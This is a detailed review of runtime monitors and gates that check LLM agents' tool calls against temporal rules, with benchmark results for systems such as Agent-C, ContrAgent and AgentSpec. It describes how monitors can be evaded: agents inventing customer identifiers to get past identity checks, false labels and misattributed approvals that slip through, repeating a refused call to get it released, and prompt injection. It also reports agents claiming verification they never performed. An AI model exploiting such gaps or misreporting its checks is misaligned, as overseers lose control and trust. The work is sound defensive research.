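Several language models, acting as agents, produced the logs. Some judges received only the log and the rules in English, and others also received examples of compliance and violation. A third group received the examples plus an error-free list, taken from the simulator, of the propositions that were true at each step. TRAC used a language model only as its labeller. The researchers scored each method over 40 runs with F1, which falls when a method misses violations or raises false alarms.

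TRAC scored highest, and even small models labelling for TRAC beat the largest models judging alone. Giving the judges error-free labels did not reliably help them, which suggests that their main difficulty was tracking order and timing, which a formula does exactly.

The scoring favours TRAC somewhat. The correct answers came from TRAC itself, run with labels from the simulator, so only a bad label could make TRAC wrong. A judge could also lose points by reading an English rule differently from the researchers who translated it into logic. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because in a separate test neither more precise wording nor the formula itself reliably improved the models' accuracy.

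The labels were far from perfect in one environment. The table shows the accuracy of the smallest labelling model and of the other five.

| Environment | Qwen 2.5 7B | Other five models |
|---|---|---|
| TextWorld | 0.87 | 0.98–0.99 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.98 | 0.98–0.99 |
| IPC-Trucks | 0.77 | 0.78–0.79 |

Every model, from a small open model to Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores just below 80% on the trucks, and the labelling prompt may explain why. It asks whether the text of an action satisfies a proposition, but several of the truck rules depend on facts that follow from earlier actions, such as whether a loading area is free. If the labeller received only the current action, a better model could not have recovered those facts.

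### Gaps of up to 1,000 steps

To test timing on its own, Alamdari and colleagues also generated logs of random observations, such as a red oval next to a deer. These are easy to label, and their order follows no real-world pattern that would help a model guess. The simple rule required event A and then, at some later step, event B. The complex rule was a tree of such sequences with 16 possible paths. Half the logs satisfied the rule, so guessing would score 50%.

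The researchers varied the gap between the events from 1 to 1,000 steps. With the simple rule, smaller models began to fail at a gap of about 10 and dropped to near chance, while the frontier models stayed accurate. With the complex rule, the frontier models also got worse as the gap grew. Accuracy on the complex rule also fell when models had to check up to 20 rules at once, or when each step described more objects.

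The study used GPT-4.1, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024 or 2025. Nobody appears to have repeated it with models from late 2026, which would probably do better. The closest newer evidence comes from *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), which tested eight frontier models on chains of logical deduction. Accuracy fell toward chance beyond ten steps, largely because the models increasingly answered that a statement could not be proved. But deduction differs from tracking events over time, and a limit of 64,000 output tokens may have held most of the models back on long proofs.

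The models in the gap test also had no tools. A current model that can run code could write a short program to check the log, and that program would serve the same purpose as the formula. Even if the newest models could judge long logs unaided, running a small labeller and a formula after every event would still take less compute, and an engineer could trace a wrong verdict to a particular label.

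### What a monitor's input has to preserve

The trouble with the trucks is an instance of a general limit, which *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) states precisely while describing AgenticRV, a system for connecting monitors to agents. AgenticRV collects events from LangGraph, a framework for building agents; the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools; and Agent2Agent, a standard for communication between agents. It puts the events into a common format, then prepares a separate input for each monitor in two stages. Projection selects the fields the monitor may receive, and abstraction turns them into the form the monitor reads, such as true or false propositions. A policy then combines the monitors' verdicts and determines whether the action is allowed.

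Both stages discard information. Let τ be a history of events, obs(τ) what the monitor receives of it, and b(τ) the correct answer, such as "allow" or "block". The monitor's input is sufficient if, for all histories τ and τ′ that can occur:

obs(τ) = obs(τ′) → b(τ) = b(τ′)

Histories that look the same to the monitor must require the same answer. Ferrando gives a short proof that an exact monitor using only this input can exist if and only if this condition holds.

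1. Suppose an exact monitor exists. It computes its answer from obs(τ) alone, so two histories with the same input get the same answer. Since the monitor is exact, that answer is correct for both.
2. Suppose the condition holds. For each possible input, pick any history that produces it and let the monitor give that history's correct answer. By the condition, every other history with the same input needs the same answer, so the monitor is always right.

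Suppose projection removes machine numbers in the factory. The monitor then can't distinguish a clear report for machine 7 followed by "energise machine 7" from a clear report for machine 8 followed by the same command, even though the first sequence is safe and the second may kill someone. The fix is to restore the machine number, because neither a better formula nor a more capable model can make up for a field that never reaches the monitor.

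A cautious monitor can block every request whose history is ambiguous. This is safe, but it also blocks harmless requests that the monitor cannot distinguish from dangerous ones. If the ambiguity is permanent, the machine never runs. For example, a monitor that cannot detect a technician stepping back into the area after the clear report can never determine whether the area is still empty.

Filtering can change what a time limit means. If a rule requires an approval within the last six events the monitor received, removing routine diagnostic events makes an old approval count as recent. An engineer who filters a log to save computation may therefore weaken a rule without changing its formula.

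In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) measured what happens when the condition fails. The test used a simulated customer-support desk and paired correct runs with copies that each contained one fault. In some copies, for example, the agent issued a refund without checking eligibility but sent the customer the same final reply. A 14-billion-parameter language model judged each run from only the customer's request and the final reply. On four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, the model did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, but it gave the same verdict on the faulty run and the matching correct run in all 151 pairs that Mohammadi compared.

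When the same model received every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults of these types and none of the 100 correct runs. The instructions mattered as well as the input. When the model received every step but was asked only about the reply, the difference between its flag rates for faulty and correct runs was 69 percentage points instead of 100.

### Two monitors with different inputs

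Ferrando tested AgenticRV on an invented agent that responds to computer incidents. The agent gathers diagnostics, saves a checkpoint, applies a destructive fix and sends a report outside the company. A temporal monitor received only the name of the action and true or false values. It required a recent approval and a recent checkpoint before the fix, and blocked reports labelled as containing a secret. A content monitor received the report's text and destination but had no record of approvals. It allowed only approved web addresses and blocked any text containing a particular marker for a secret key.

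Ferrando ran seven scripted sequences with 34 requests in total, of which six were unsafe.

| Active monitors | Unsafe requests carried out (of 6) | Safe requests blocked (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| Temporal only | 2 | 0 |
| Content only | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The content monitor alone let the agent apply the fix twice, once without approval and once with an expired approval. The temporal monitor alone let through a report to an unapproved address and a report that contained a secret but was labelled "not secret". Its rule was correct in the second case, but it relied on the false label. The content monitor caught the mistake because it checked the text rather than the label. A second labeller helps most when it uses different evidence, since two labellers that use the same evidence are likely to make the same mistakes. Ferrando wrote both the requests and the rules, so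 the zero in the last row shows that the monitors can work together but doesn't estimate how often they would fail in practice.

### An approval for the wrong incident

In a second experiment, the agent needed approval for each incident before reporting it. Approval happened in LangGraph, and the agent sent reports through MCP. Seven sequences contained eight report requests, six of them unsafe. Ferrando kept both monitors active and changed only what the temporal monitor received.

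| Input to the temporal monitor | Unsafe reports sent (of 6) | Safe reports blocked (of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals and reports, separated by incident | 0 | 0 |
| The same events, without incident identifiers | 1 | 0 |
| Reports only | 0 | 2 |

All three rows used the same formula. In the second row, someone approved a report about incident A, but the agent sent one about incident B. Without the identifiers, the monitor's input was the same as if the report had been about A, so it allowed the request. In the third row, the monitor received no approvals, so it blocked every request that needed one, including both legitimate reports.

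AgenticRV doesn't automatically match approvals to incidents, so the developer has to attach the identifier that links them and make sure it is right. In the factory, every clear report needs a machine number from a source more reliable than a technician's memory of which machine she was in.

### The time each check takes

Ferrando also measured the delay that monitors add on an Apple M3 Pro computer. A guarded tool call took 0.30 milliseconds on average with no monitors, 0.57 with one and 1.17 with eight.

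These figures cover only the time AgenticRV takes to pass events around. The test monitors returned an answer immediately, so the figures exclude the time to evaluate a real rule. They also exclude start-up, simultaneous requests, monitors on other computers and delays in MCP or Agent2Agent. A labeller that needs a model would usually add much more. When Xiao and colleagues compared defences against malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs, their own pattern matching added 0.16 milliseconds per call, a classifier about 50 and a language-model filter about 500. A half-second delay is negligible before a refund, but a person can step into a machine in that time, and the delay also uses up part of any freshness bound.

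### Why an agent's word is not evidence of approval

Suppose the factory's agent attaches the note "area confirmed clear" to its request. It might write this after a real report, after misreading one, or because an attacker planted the sentence in a document it read. The note is identical in all three cases and establishes only that the agent wrote it, so a label based on it cannot separate the safe history from the dangerous ones.

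AgenticRV takes approvals from a separate function that the application's developer controls. In Ferrando's example with a language model, the model can choose an action and add a note, but the temporal monitor never receives the note. In one sequence of the incident experiment, the report request contained a claim of approval, and the gate blocked the report. Xiao and colleagues similarly separate propositions that the agent's actions decide from those that its environment decides, such as permissions and tool results.

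Agents sometimes claim to have made checks that do not appear in their logs. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that occasionally returned a wrong number. Claude Opus 4.8 repeated a calculation in two of 30 runs. In another three, it wrote a phrase such as "double-check" but never repeated a calculation.

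The three claims may still be true, because the detector counted only exact repeats of an earlier calculation as checks. Models often replaced a wrong number with another value, usually without comment, and the detector recorded no check in those cases. Depending on the model, such quiet replacements made up between 10% and 85% of the cases in which the researchers could tell what had happened to the wrong number. When people reviewed the labels, those for verification were the least reliable, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.29 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). "The agent checked its result" is therefore hard to label, even with a complete log. A monitor can much more easily label "the agent called the checking tool and the tool returned a pass", provided the agent cannot write the tool's answer.

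The same care applies when a language model does the labelling. If it reads a transcript that includes the agent's own messages, it may set the label because the agent confidently claimed to have approval. Giving the labeller only records that the agent cannot write is safer. In the factory, the clear report could come from a button beside the machine that the technician presses and the agent cannot access. The agent's statements can still be a reason to block a command. If the agent writes that nobody has confirmed the area is clear, the gate can block the command on that alone, and the worst result is a short delay.

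## Blocking an agent's tool call before it runs

To issue a refund or start a machine, a language model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text with a tool's name and arguments. Ordinary software then reads that text and runs the tool. Developers can turn a monitor into a gate by placing it between these two steps. The monitor tests the trace with the proposed call added, then either releases the call or refuses it and leaves it out of the trace.

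After blocking a call, the gate can end the run, pass the decision to a person, or have the model write a different call. This choice strongly affects whether the agent finishes its task.

### Agent-C's rules and its solver

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, a gate that has the model write a different call. Each event in its trace has four parts: the tool, the arguments, facts about the state that Agent-C reads just before the call, and the tool's output. Developers write rules mainly with two predicates:

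- Before(P, φ₁, Q, φ₂): if the agent calls tool P while φ₁ holds, it must have called tool Q earlier in a way that satisfies φ₂.
- After(P, φ₁, Q, φ₂): if the agent calls P while φ₁ holds, it must call Q later in a way that satisfies φ₂.

Of the three other predicates, one requires a sequence of calls, one sets a condition on every call to a tool, and one requires at least one such call. Conditions can refer to the output of an earlier call. They can also include a state predicate, which runs a read-only lookup supplied by the tool's developer, for example to check whether a customer used a given payment method for an order.

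*Before* is the "once" operator with data attached. Agent-C translates it into first-order logic, the ordinary logic of "for all" and "there exists":

∀t: (toolₜ = P ∧ φ₁) → ∃t′ < t: (toolₜ′ = Q ∧ φ₂)

The translation of *After* uses t′ > t instead. Agent-C then sends the rules and the trace, including the proposed call, to Z3, a solver that determines whether any assignment of values makes a formula true. Z3 checks whether some continuation of the trace satisfies every rule. If none does, the call would create a bad prefix, and Agent-C refuses it. Agent-C also refuses the call if Z3 doesn't find an answer within two minutes.

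### Authenticating before reading an order

Kamath and colleagues test Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. The shop's policy requires the agent to identify the customer by email, or by name and zip code, before doing anything else. In one task, customer Sofia Li wants to return a digital camera. An agent guarded by DynaGuard, which uses a language model as a judge, opened her order and disclosed its details without first identifying her.

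Agent-C's rule is a *Before* rule. Before the agent reads an order, it must have looked up a customer by email. The lookup must have found someone, the order must exist, and that person must own it. Here is how the rule applies, ending with an invented request for someone else's order.

| Proposed call | Earlier customer lookup | Can the rule still hold? | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read Li's order | none | no | refuse |
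| Look up customer by Li's email | none | yes | release |
| Read Li's order | found Li, who owns the order | yes | release |
| Read another customer's order | found Li, who does not own it | no | refuse |

In the first row, reading the order would be the first event in the trace, but the rule requires another event before it. No later event can meet that requirement, so Z3 finds no solution. After the refusal, the model can still look up the customer and then make the same request successfully.

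The rule relies on the shop's identity check, which anyone who knows Li's email address can pass. Agent-C will then release her order to them.

The shop also requires refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card. Checking this policy depends on the state predicate because the trace may not show how the customer paid. In one task, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to PayPal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to comply, even though its instructions included the policy. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the customer to a human.

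### Getting a different call from the model

A language model chooses each token, a small unit of text, from a probability distribution. If developers can access these probabilities, as they can with open-weight models, Agent-C can intervene while the model is writing. The model writes the tool's name and then the arguments one by one, and Agent-C deletes any argument of the wrong type. Once the call is complete, Agent-C reads the state and uses Z3 to check whether the call breaks a rule. If it does, Agent-C deletes the text back to the tool's name and samples again, with a penalty on repeating the same violation. This method, called constrained generation with backtracking, doesn't require the model to process its whole prompt again.

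Companies that sell access to closed models do not provide all of these probabilities. For those models, Agent-C discards the whole call and sends the prompt again. If several attempts fail, it adds an error message to the prompt, listing possible reasons. The researchers ran Claude at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model nearly always give the same answer to the same prompt, so when Claude changed a rejected call, the error message was probably often the reason.

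Kamath and colleagues compared backtracking with re-prompting on the small open model Qwen3-8B. Both methods gave full compliance, but the model used fewer tokens and completed more tasks with backtracking. On retail tasks, it wrote an average of 359 tokens per step and completed 42.1% of tasks with backtracking, compared with 600 tokens and 36.5% with re-prompting.

### Results on customer-service tasks

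The tests used 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. They also used 17 adversarial tasks for each domain, in which the simulated customer tries to get something the policy forbids. The table shows how often two closed models followed the policy without a guard.

| Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Retail, ordinary | 93.0% | 91.9% |
| Airline, ordinary | 70.0% | 71.3% |
| Retail, adversarial | 23.5% | 70.6% |
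| Airline, adversarial | 47.1% | 78.4% |
| All tasks | 77.4% | 83.7% |

Agent-C raises every figure in the table to 100%. Both models date from 2025, and current ones would probably break fewer rules even without a guard.

The agents also scored slightly higher on utility, the share of tasks they completed while following the policy. According to the ICLR 2026 abstract of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, utility rose from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5. Some of the gain may come from agents doing the same tasks in the permitted way rather than completing more of them, because an unguarded agent that gave a customer the right refund after skipping a check scores zero for that task.

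The comparison with other guards used open models. These results are for Qwen3-32B on ordinary retail tasks, but the times are averages over retail and airline tasks.

| Guard | Policy followed | Utility | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 333 s |
| AgentSpec (hand-written rules) | 84.1% | 37.4% | 409 s |
| DynaGuard (language-model judge) | 77.1% | 9.6% | 494 s |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 480 s |

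Tasks took 44% longer with Agent-C than with no guard. On airline tasks, the same model had a higher utility with AgentSpec (38.7%) than with Agent-C (35.8%), though it broke the policy in about a fifth of the AgentSpec runs. Kamath and colleagues did not run the other guards on Claude or GPT-5, so these results don't show how much of Agent-C's advantage would remain with a stronger model.

### What the 100% covers

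The perfect score follows largely from the design. Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace complies with the rules, it still complies after adding any call that Agent-C releases. The experiments measure compliance with the policies the researchers had encoded as rules, so a lower score would have indicated a bug or a badly translated policy. The reported harm rate of 0% adds little information, because a run counts as harmful only if the agent broke the policy.

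The guarantee is weaker for *After* rules because a gate can block a call, such as opening a file, but cannot make the agent perform a required later call, such as closing it. If the model tries to finish while a required call is still missing, Agent-C ends the run with an error, and the theorem about complete runs does not cover runs that end this way.

In their formal model, Kamath and colleagues explicitly assume that only the agent's own calls change the tool state. This assumption is the most important limit for actions whose safety depends on timing. It is reasonable in τ-bench, where the simulated customer only writes messages, but in a real shop, a customer can cancel an order on the website while the agent is processing a return.

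The factory breaks the assumption that only the agent changes the facts that Agent-C's rules depend on. A developer could write most of the example machine's rule for Agent-C. A *Before* rule would require a report that the same machine is clear, one state lookup would count the locks on its switch, and another would read the clock so that the gate could reject old reports. Suppose Agent-C finds no locks and a report ten seconds old, and releases the "energise" call. If a technician steps inside after the lookup but before the machine starts, the trace still satisfies the rule, because it contains the values that Agent-C read. The theorem remains true of the trace, but without the assumption it does not hold for the world.

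Checking more often would shorten the gap between the lookup and the action, but the formal guarantee would still not cover that gap, because some things, such as the clock, change without any call from the agent.

### Two later gates

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for language-model agents. Temporal logic, which Agent-C uses, was the most common formal basis, with 13 studies. Agent-C is less typical in checking each call before it runs. Only seven of the studies, three of them using temporal logic, enforced rules at runtime. More than twice as many checked a plan before the agent started, and most of these needed a workflow fixed in advance.

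Dantas and colleagues give their lowest grade, "very low", to the evidence that temporal-logic enforcement reaches 100% compliance in closed domains, which means that further studies would probably find substantially different figures. The grade seems harsh for Agent-C's figure, which a proof supports, but fair as a warning about domains where rules and facts are less exact.

Two more gates appeared after the reviewers searched for studies in May 2026. Elkoussy and Perez published AgentLTL in July, and Xiao and colleagues published ContrAgent in September. The three gates differ in their rules and in what they do after a violation.

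| | Agent-C | AgentLTL | ContrAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Before, After and state predicates | Temporal logic with "for all" and "there exists" over values in the trace | Pairs of temporal formulas, one for the environment and one for the agent |
| Check | Solver query | Evaluation of the rules on the trace so far | Formula progression |
| After a violation | Has the model write another call | Warns, or stops the run after repeated violations | Refuses, redirects or asks a person |
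| Live tests | Customer service | Procedures built from arithmetic tools | Customer service |

Elkoussy and Perez compared two ways for the gate to respond when a call breaks a rule. With "block-and-warn", the gate blocks the call and returns the reason, but lets the call through if the agent repeats it with the same arguments. With "soft-block", the gate ends the run after three violations of the same rule. The tasks required 2 to 50 calls to tools that did fixed integer arithmetic and had names such as "tool_a", so agents could not rely on prior knowledge of them. Each run's score was the weighted share of its rules that the agent satisfied.

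Across seven models, the average score was 0.76 without a gate, 0.85 with block-and-warn and 0.75 with soft-block. Block-and-warn helped five models and slightly hurt two. Soft-block, which stops the run, left three models with lower scores than no gate because they could no longer recover from their mistakes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, scored 0.60 without a gate, 0.87 with block-and-warn and 0.53 with soft-block. Agents rarely repeated a refused call, so much of the remaining loss under block-and-warn probably came from required calls that they never made. Block-and-warn is still unsuitable for the factory machine, because an agent could start it by repeating the refused call.

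Each ContrAgent rule is a contract with an assumption about the environment, such as that a policy service supplies valid permissions, and a guarantee that the agent must keep while the assumption holds. If something goes wrong, the operator can find out whether the environment or the agent broke the contract. By default the gate refuses a call that would break a contract, but the contract can instead specify a safer replacement or a request to a human. The model receives a message that identifies the contract and, where possible, the next step, such as checking the refund policy. If a rule requires a particular next action, ContrAgent prompts the agent to take it and refuses all others.

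Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent live on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. They used 40 tasks in each of seven domains, including banking and healthcare. The procedures allow some of the tasks and forbid others.

| Guard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | |
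| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
| Language model judging each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

When the researchers switched to a weaker agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompt alone blocked 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. Completion of permitted tasks fell to 68% with ContrAgent, because the gate does not make a weak agent more capable. Two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, whose software ContrAgent grew out of, so an independent test would be useful.

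The same contracts did less well on recordings of unsafe runs from 23 models, catching about 75% of them. Perfect labels for the most influential proposition would have raised that rate by only 0.3 percentage points, and Xiao and colleagues attribute the missed runs to gaps in the contracts.

A separate test covered prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on GPT-4o and estimated that ContrAgent would have cut the attack success rate from 47.7% to 11.1%. A replay ends at the first refusal, so it cannot show whether the agent would then have tried something else. Across all the models they tested, 82% of the attacks that got through involved no malicious tool call, so a monitor that checks only tool calls would have had no malicious call to block.

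Both later gates still rely on the assumption about a changing world. ContrAgent's contracts can refer to the environment only through events that reach the agent's interface, and a technician stepping into a machine produces no such event. ContrAgent can measure how long ago something happened, but its formal model doesn't include this feature. The live tests did not examine the problem. τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench in which the customer can also change the shared state, would have been a better test, but Xiao and colleagues used it only to score recorded runs.

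### What a refusal does to the task

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens to a task after a verifier rejects an action, using two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on τ-bench. In the guarded version, the same model also served as a verifier that checked each proposed action against the policy. The agent could revise a rejected action up to three times per turn.

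The verifier intercepted actions that violated the policy in up to 94% of runs, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking the policy. After at least one rejection, GPT-OSS-20B completed its task 21% of the time in the easier domain and almost never in the harder retail domain. Runs with the verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as runs without it. In many of the violations, agents invented customer identifiers to get past the identity check.

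These results differ from those of Agent-C, which raised utility on the same benchmark. The verifier is a more likely cause of the difference than model size, because Qwen3-8B is smaller than either of Sah and colleagues' models and still reached 42% on retail tasks with Agent-C. A language model can reject a harmless call or give unhelpful advice, while a solver refuses a call only when it cannot find a way to satisfy the rules. The other language-model judges, DynaGuard and the one on SOPBench, also reduced completion. But the studies used different limits on conversation length and definitions of a violation, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

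Agent-C's order rule also prevents the model from passing the check with an invented identifier, because the rule compares the owner recorded in the shop's database with the result of the customer lookup, and the model writes neither. A further weakness of Sah and colleagues' verifier was that after three rejections in one turn, it let the last proposal through by default. They chose this to keep runs going and counted any resulting violations, but a monitor that guards dangerous machinery has to keep blocking unsafe calls.

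An agent can't get past some refusals by rewriting the call. If the factory's gate refuses "energise" because nobody has reported the area clear, the agent has to wait or ask a technician to look, and the refusal message should state this. Even a clear message may not be enough. In SOPBench's healthcare tasks, completion fell from 90% to 83% with ContrAgent because the agent didn't try again after a refusal, even though it was free to.

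A solver can also allow an action that leaves the agent unable to meet a later requirement. When Z3 searches for a continuation, it can assume any future events the logic allows, even ones nobody could bring about. Suppose an agent at a plant must close a valve after opening it, but the motor that closes the valve is broken. Z3 still finds a continuation in which the agent calls "close", so Agent-C lets the agent open the valve. To block that call, Agent-C would need a model of the motor, which is the kind of knowledge a shield uses.

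Elkoussy and Perez warn that refusing a call in the middle of a transaction can leave a system in an inconsistent state. Suppose an airline's agent cancels a customer's old flight, and the gate then refuses the new booking because the customer has not confirmed the price. The customer now has no seat, even though both decisions followed the rules. The rule G(cancel_old → O price_confirmed) would prevent this by blocking the cancellation until the price is confirmed, while the customer still has a seat, but someone has to think of this sequence before an agent attempts it.

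## Hazards that no written rule covers

A monitor enforces only the rules it has. Suppose that in the invented factory, switching on machine 7 also starts a conveyor that feeds machine 8, where someone is clearing a jam. Machine 7 has a fresh clear report and no lock on it, so the monitor allows the command. Every label is right and the monitor evaluates the formula correctly, but no rule covers the conveyor.

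For software agents, gaps like this may matter more than wrong labels. Xiao and colleagues blamed gaps in the contracts for the unsafe runs that ContrAgent missed.

Experts can write rules in advance, a program can translate them from English, or a model can write them during the task, based on the actual scene.

### Rules that experts write in advance

AgentSpec, the hand-written baseline in several of the experiments above, is a small language for such rules. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give each rule a trigger, a check and an enforcement. The trigger is an event, such as the agent being about to pour something. The check is a list of predicates, which are functions that return true or false. If all of them return true, AgentSpec stops the agent, asks the user, tells the language model to reconsider or runs a different action. This rule prevents spills:

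```
rule @stop_pouring_damage
trigger pour
check !is_into_wettable_object
enforce stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", and the predicate contains a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. If the agent is about to pour a mug of water onto a laptop, AgentSpec stops it because laptops are not on the list. AgentSpec would also stop the agent from watering a plant that nobody had listed.

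AgentSpec has no temporal operators, so a developer has to code any timing into a predicate. The factory's rule would become two AgentSpec rules, because a rule takes effect only when all its predicates are true. One would stop "energise" if a lock is in place, and the other would stop it if nobody has reported the area clear in the last 30 seconds. An action that triggers no rule goes ahead.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun tested AgentSpec on household tasks from *SafeAgentBench* (2024), a benchmark for robot agents in a simulated home. They wrote 12 rules for 250 dangerous tasks, and the spill rule alone covered 96 of them. Without the rules, the agent carried out up to 79% of the dangerous tasks, depending on the hazard category, but with them it carried out none in any of the ten categories. Completion of harmless tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%, and checking the predicates took about a millisecond.

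AgentSpec did much worse when RoboSafe's developers ran it on the same benchmark. The two studies used different agents, but the rules probably account for much of the gap. Wang, Poskitt and Sun wrote their rules from descriptions of the benchmark's risks, so they knew which hazards to cover. An expert who has to imagine the hazards beforehand will miss some.

### Translating rules from English

Safety manuals and company policies already contain many rules in English, and language models can translate them into temporal logic. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the translations are correct, meaning that exactly the same traces satisfy the translation and the reference formula. The table shows results from one run each of two large models and the average for a small translator that the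 researchers built to run on a robot.

| Sentences to translate | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Small translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 678 instructions to a robot that visits places and moves objects | 91.0% | 88.5% | 80.0% |
| 1,992 sentences with nested conditions | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.3% |
| 599 commands to a rover in a mine | 97.2% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

For the robot and rover commands, the small translator answers a fixed list of questions, such as whether the robot must never enter some place, and a program assembles the formula from the answers. The output is always a valid formula, but it can only be right if the list contains the questions that the sentence needs. Schön and colleagues express this as a product. If E is the event that the translator is able to produce a formula with the intended meaning, then

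P(correct) = P(E) × P(correct | E)

For the 678 robot instructions, the questions covered 674 of the intended formulas, so P(E) is about 99.4%. The translator's overall accuracy was 80.0%, so it was right about 80.5% of the time when the questions covered the intended formula. Nearly all its mistakes came from wrong answers rather than missing questions. The same product applies to a monitor, so its chance of catching a hazard can't exceed the chance that some rule covers it.

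Real requirements are often less explicit than robot commands. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) had six models from 2025 translate 15 requirements from software documents, five times each. Accuracy on a single attempt ranged from 63% for GPT-5 mini to 83% for GPT-5.2. The models did well when a requirement had a clear trigger and response, and badly when it concerned permissions, exceptions or different roles. For example, under one requirement, only the person who started a call could talk and everyone else could only listen, but many translations covered just the speaker or just the listeners.

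Current models would probably score higher, but some errors come from the English input. *LTLGuard* (2026), a paper on another translator, reports a benchmark sentence too garbled to understand even with the correct formula beside it.

### A formula that reads well and means the wrong thing

Newcomb and Ochoa found only two syntax errors in their 450 formulas. In 23 cases, however, the formula could be true even though someone had broken the requirement, and an automatic syntax check would miss these cases.

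The models did worst on a requirement that permits manual override of an automatic mode except during two conditions called EMCON and HERO. Only 17% of the translations were right. GPT-5 mini produced this formula, with the propositions renamed here:

G((auto ∧ ¬emcon ∧ ¬hero) → X override)

X means "at the next step", so the formula means that whenever the automatic mode is on and neither condition holds, the system permits override at the next step. This is not equivalent to the requirement, although it sounds similar, because an "if … then" statement is false only when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false. During EMCON the "if" part is false, so the formula holds whether or not the system permits override. The table compares the formula with the requirement while the automatic mode is on, ignoring the one-step delay.

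| Situation | Formula | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Neither condition, override permitted | true | met |
| Neither condition, override refused | false | broken |
| EMCON, override refused | true | met |
| EMCON, override permitted | true | broken |

The formula gives the right verdict in three situations and the wrong one in the situation the exception was written for. A monitor built from it would work correctly in everyday operation but raise no alarm when the system permitted override during EMCON. The formula lacks G(override → (¬emcon ∧ ¬hero)). In the factory, the same mistake would turn "the agent may energise the machine *only if* the area is clear" into "the agent may energise the machine *if* the area is clear", which forbids nothing.

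More elaborate automatic checks don't solve the problem. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) tested whether each formula from its translator was well formed, satisfiable by some trace and not trivially true. About 86% of the formulas passed all three checks, but only 27.8% had the intended meaning, so more than half of all formulas passed despite being wrong. The models in the table above are far more accurate on their own tests, but these checks would be no better at finding their remaining mistakes.

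A test trace that breaks the requirement is more useful. If an engineer writes a short trace in which the system permits override during EMCON and the monitor reports no violation, the formula is wrong. Newcomb and Ochoa recommend inspecting every "if … then" with special care, and suggest ltl2timeline, which draws a formula as a timeline for people who can't read the notation. They also had each model write an English explanation of its formula. These explanations help with difficult formulas, but a model that gets the logic wrong may still write one that matches the requirement.

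Translating guidelines into code leads to similar mistakes. Wang, Poskitt and Sun gave OpenAI's o1 model ten household safety guidelines and had it write the AgentSpec predicates. Its code for a guideline about what not to heat on a stove missed a kettle full of wine, and its code for a vague guideline about pouring liquids banned all pouring, including watering plants. The paper reports a recall of 71%, which would mean the rules missed almost three in ten dangerous tasks, but it also reports that they stopped 95.56% of them.

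### Rules generated during the task

In RoboSafe, the guard for robot agents from the simulated-home experiments, a vision-language model (which reads both images and text) writes the rules as the agent works. This means nobody has to foresee hazards like the fork in the microwave. *RoboSafe* describes a forward check for dangers in the current scene and a backward check for dangers that build up over several steps.

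The forward check runs before every action:

1. The model lists the objects in the camera image, with their states and materials.
2. RoboSafe retrieves the three most similar cases from its memory, giving 60% of the weight to the action and 40% to the surroundings. The memory starts with eight examples.
3. With these cases as a guide, the model explains what could go wrong and writes predicates in Python, for example to check whether the robot is holding a knife, fork or hammer.
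4. A Python interpreter runs the predicates, and RoboSafe blocks the action if any of them detects a danger.
5. RoboSafe adds the new predicates to its memory, provided they ran without an error.

For the backward check, the model reads the agent's instruction at the start of the task and infers rules about the order of actions. The three kinds of rules each have a direct equivalent in temporal logic. The interval in the second row is measured in steps.

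| Kind | Example | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Prerequisite | Take the fork out before turning on the microwave | G(microwave_on → O fork_removed) |
| Obligation | Turn off the stove within two steps of turning it on | G(stove_on → F[0,2] stove_off) |
| Adjacency | One action must come straight after another | G(trigger → X response) |

If the agent is about to break one of these rules, RoboSafe inserts the missing action and then returns the agent to its original plan, which a gate does not do.

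### Results on SafeAgentBench

The developers tested RoboSafe with three agents built on GPT-4o. In the table, a correct refusal means the guard blocked a dangerous task and gave the right reason. The column for long tasks shows how often the agent produced a plan that followed every ordering rule.

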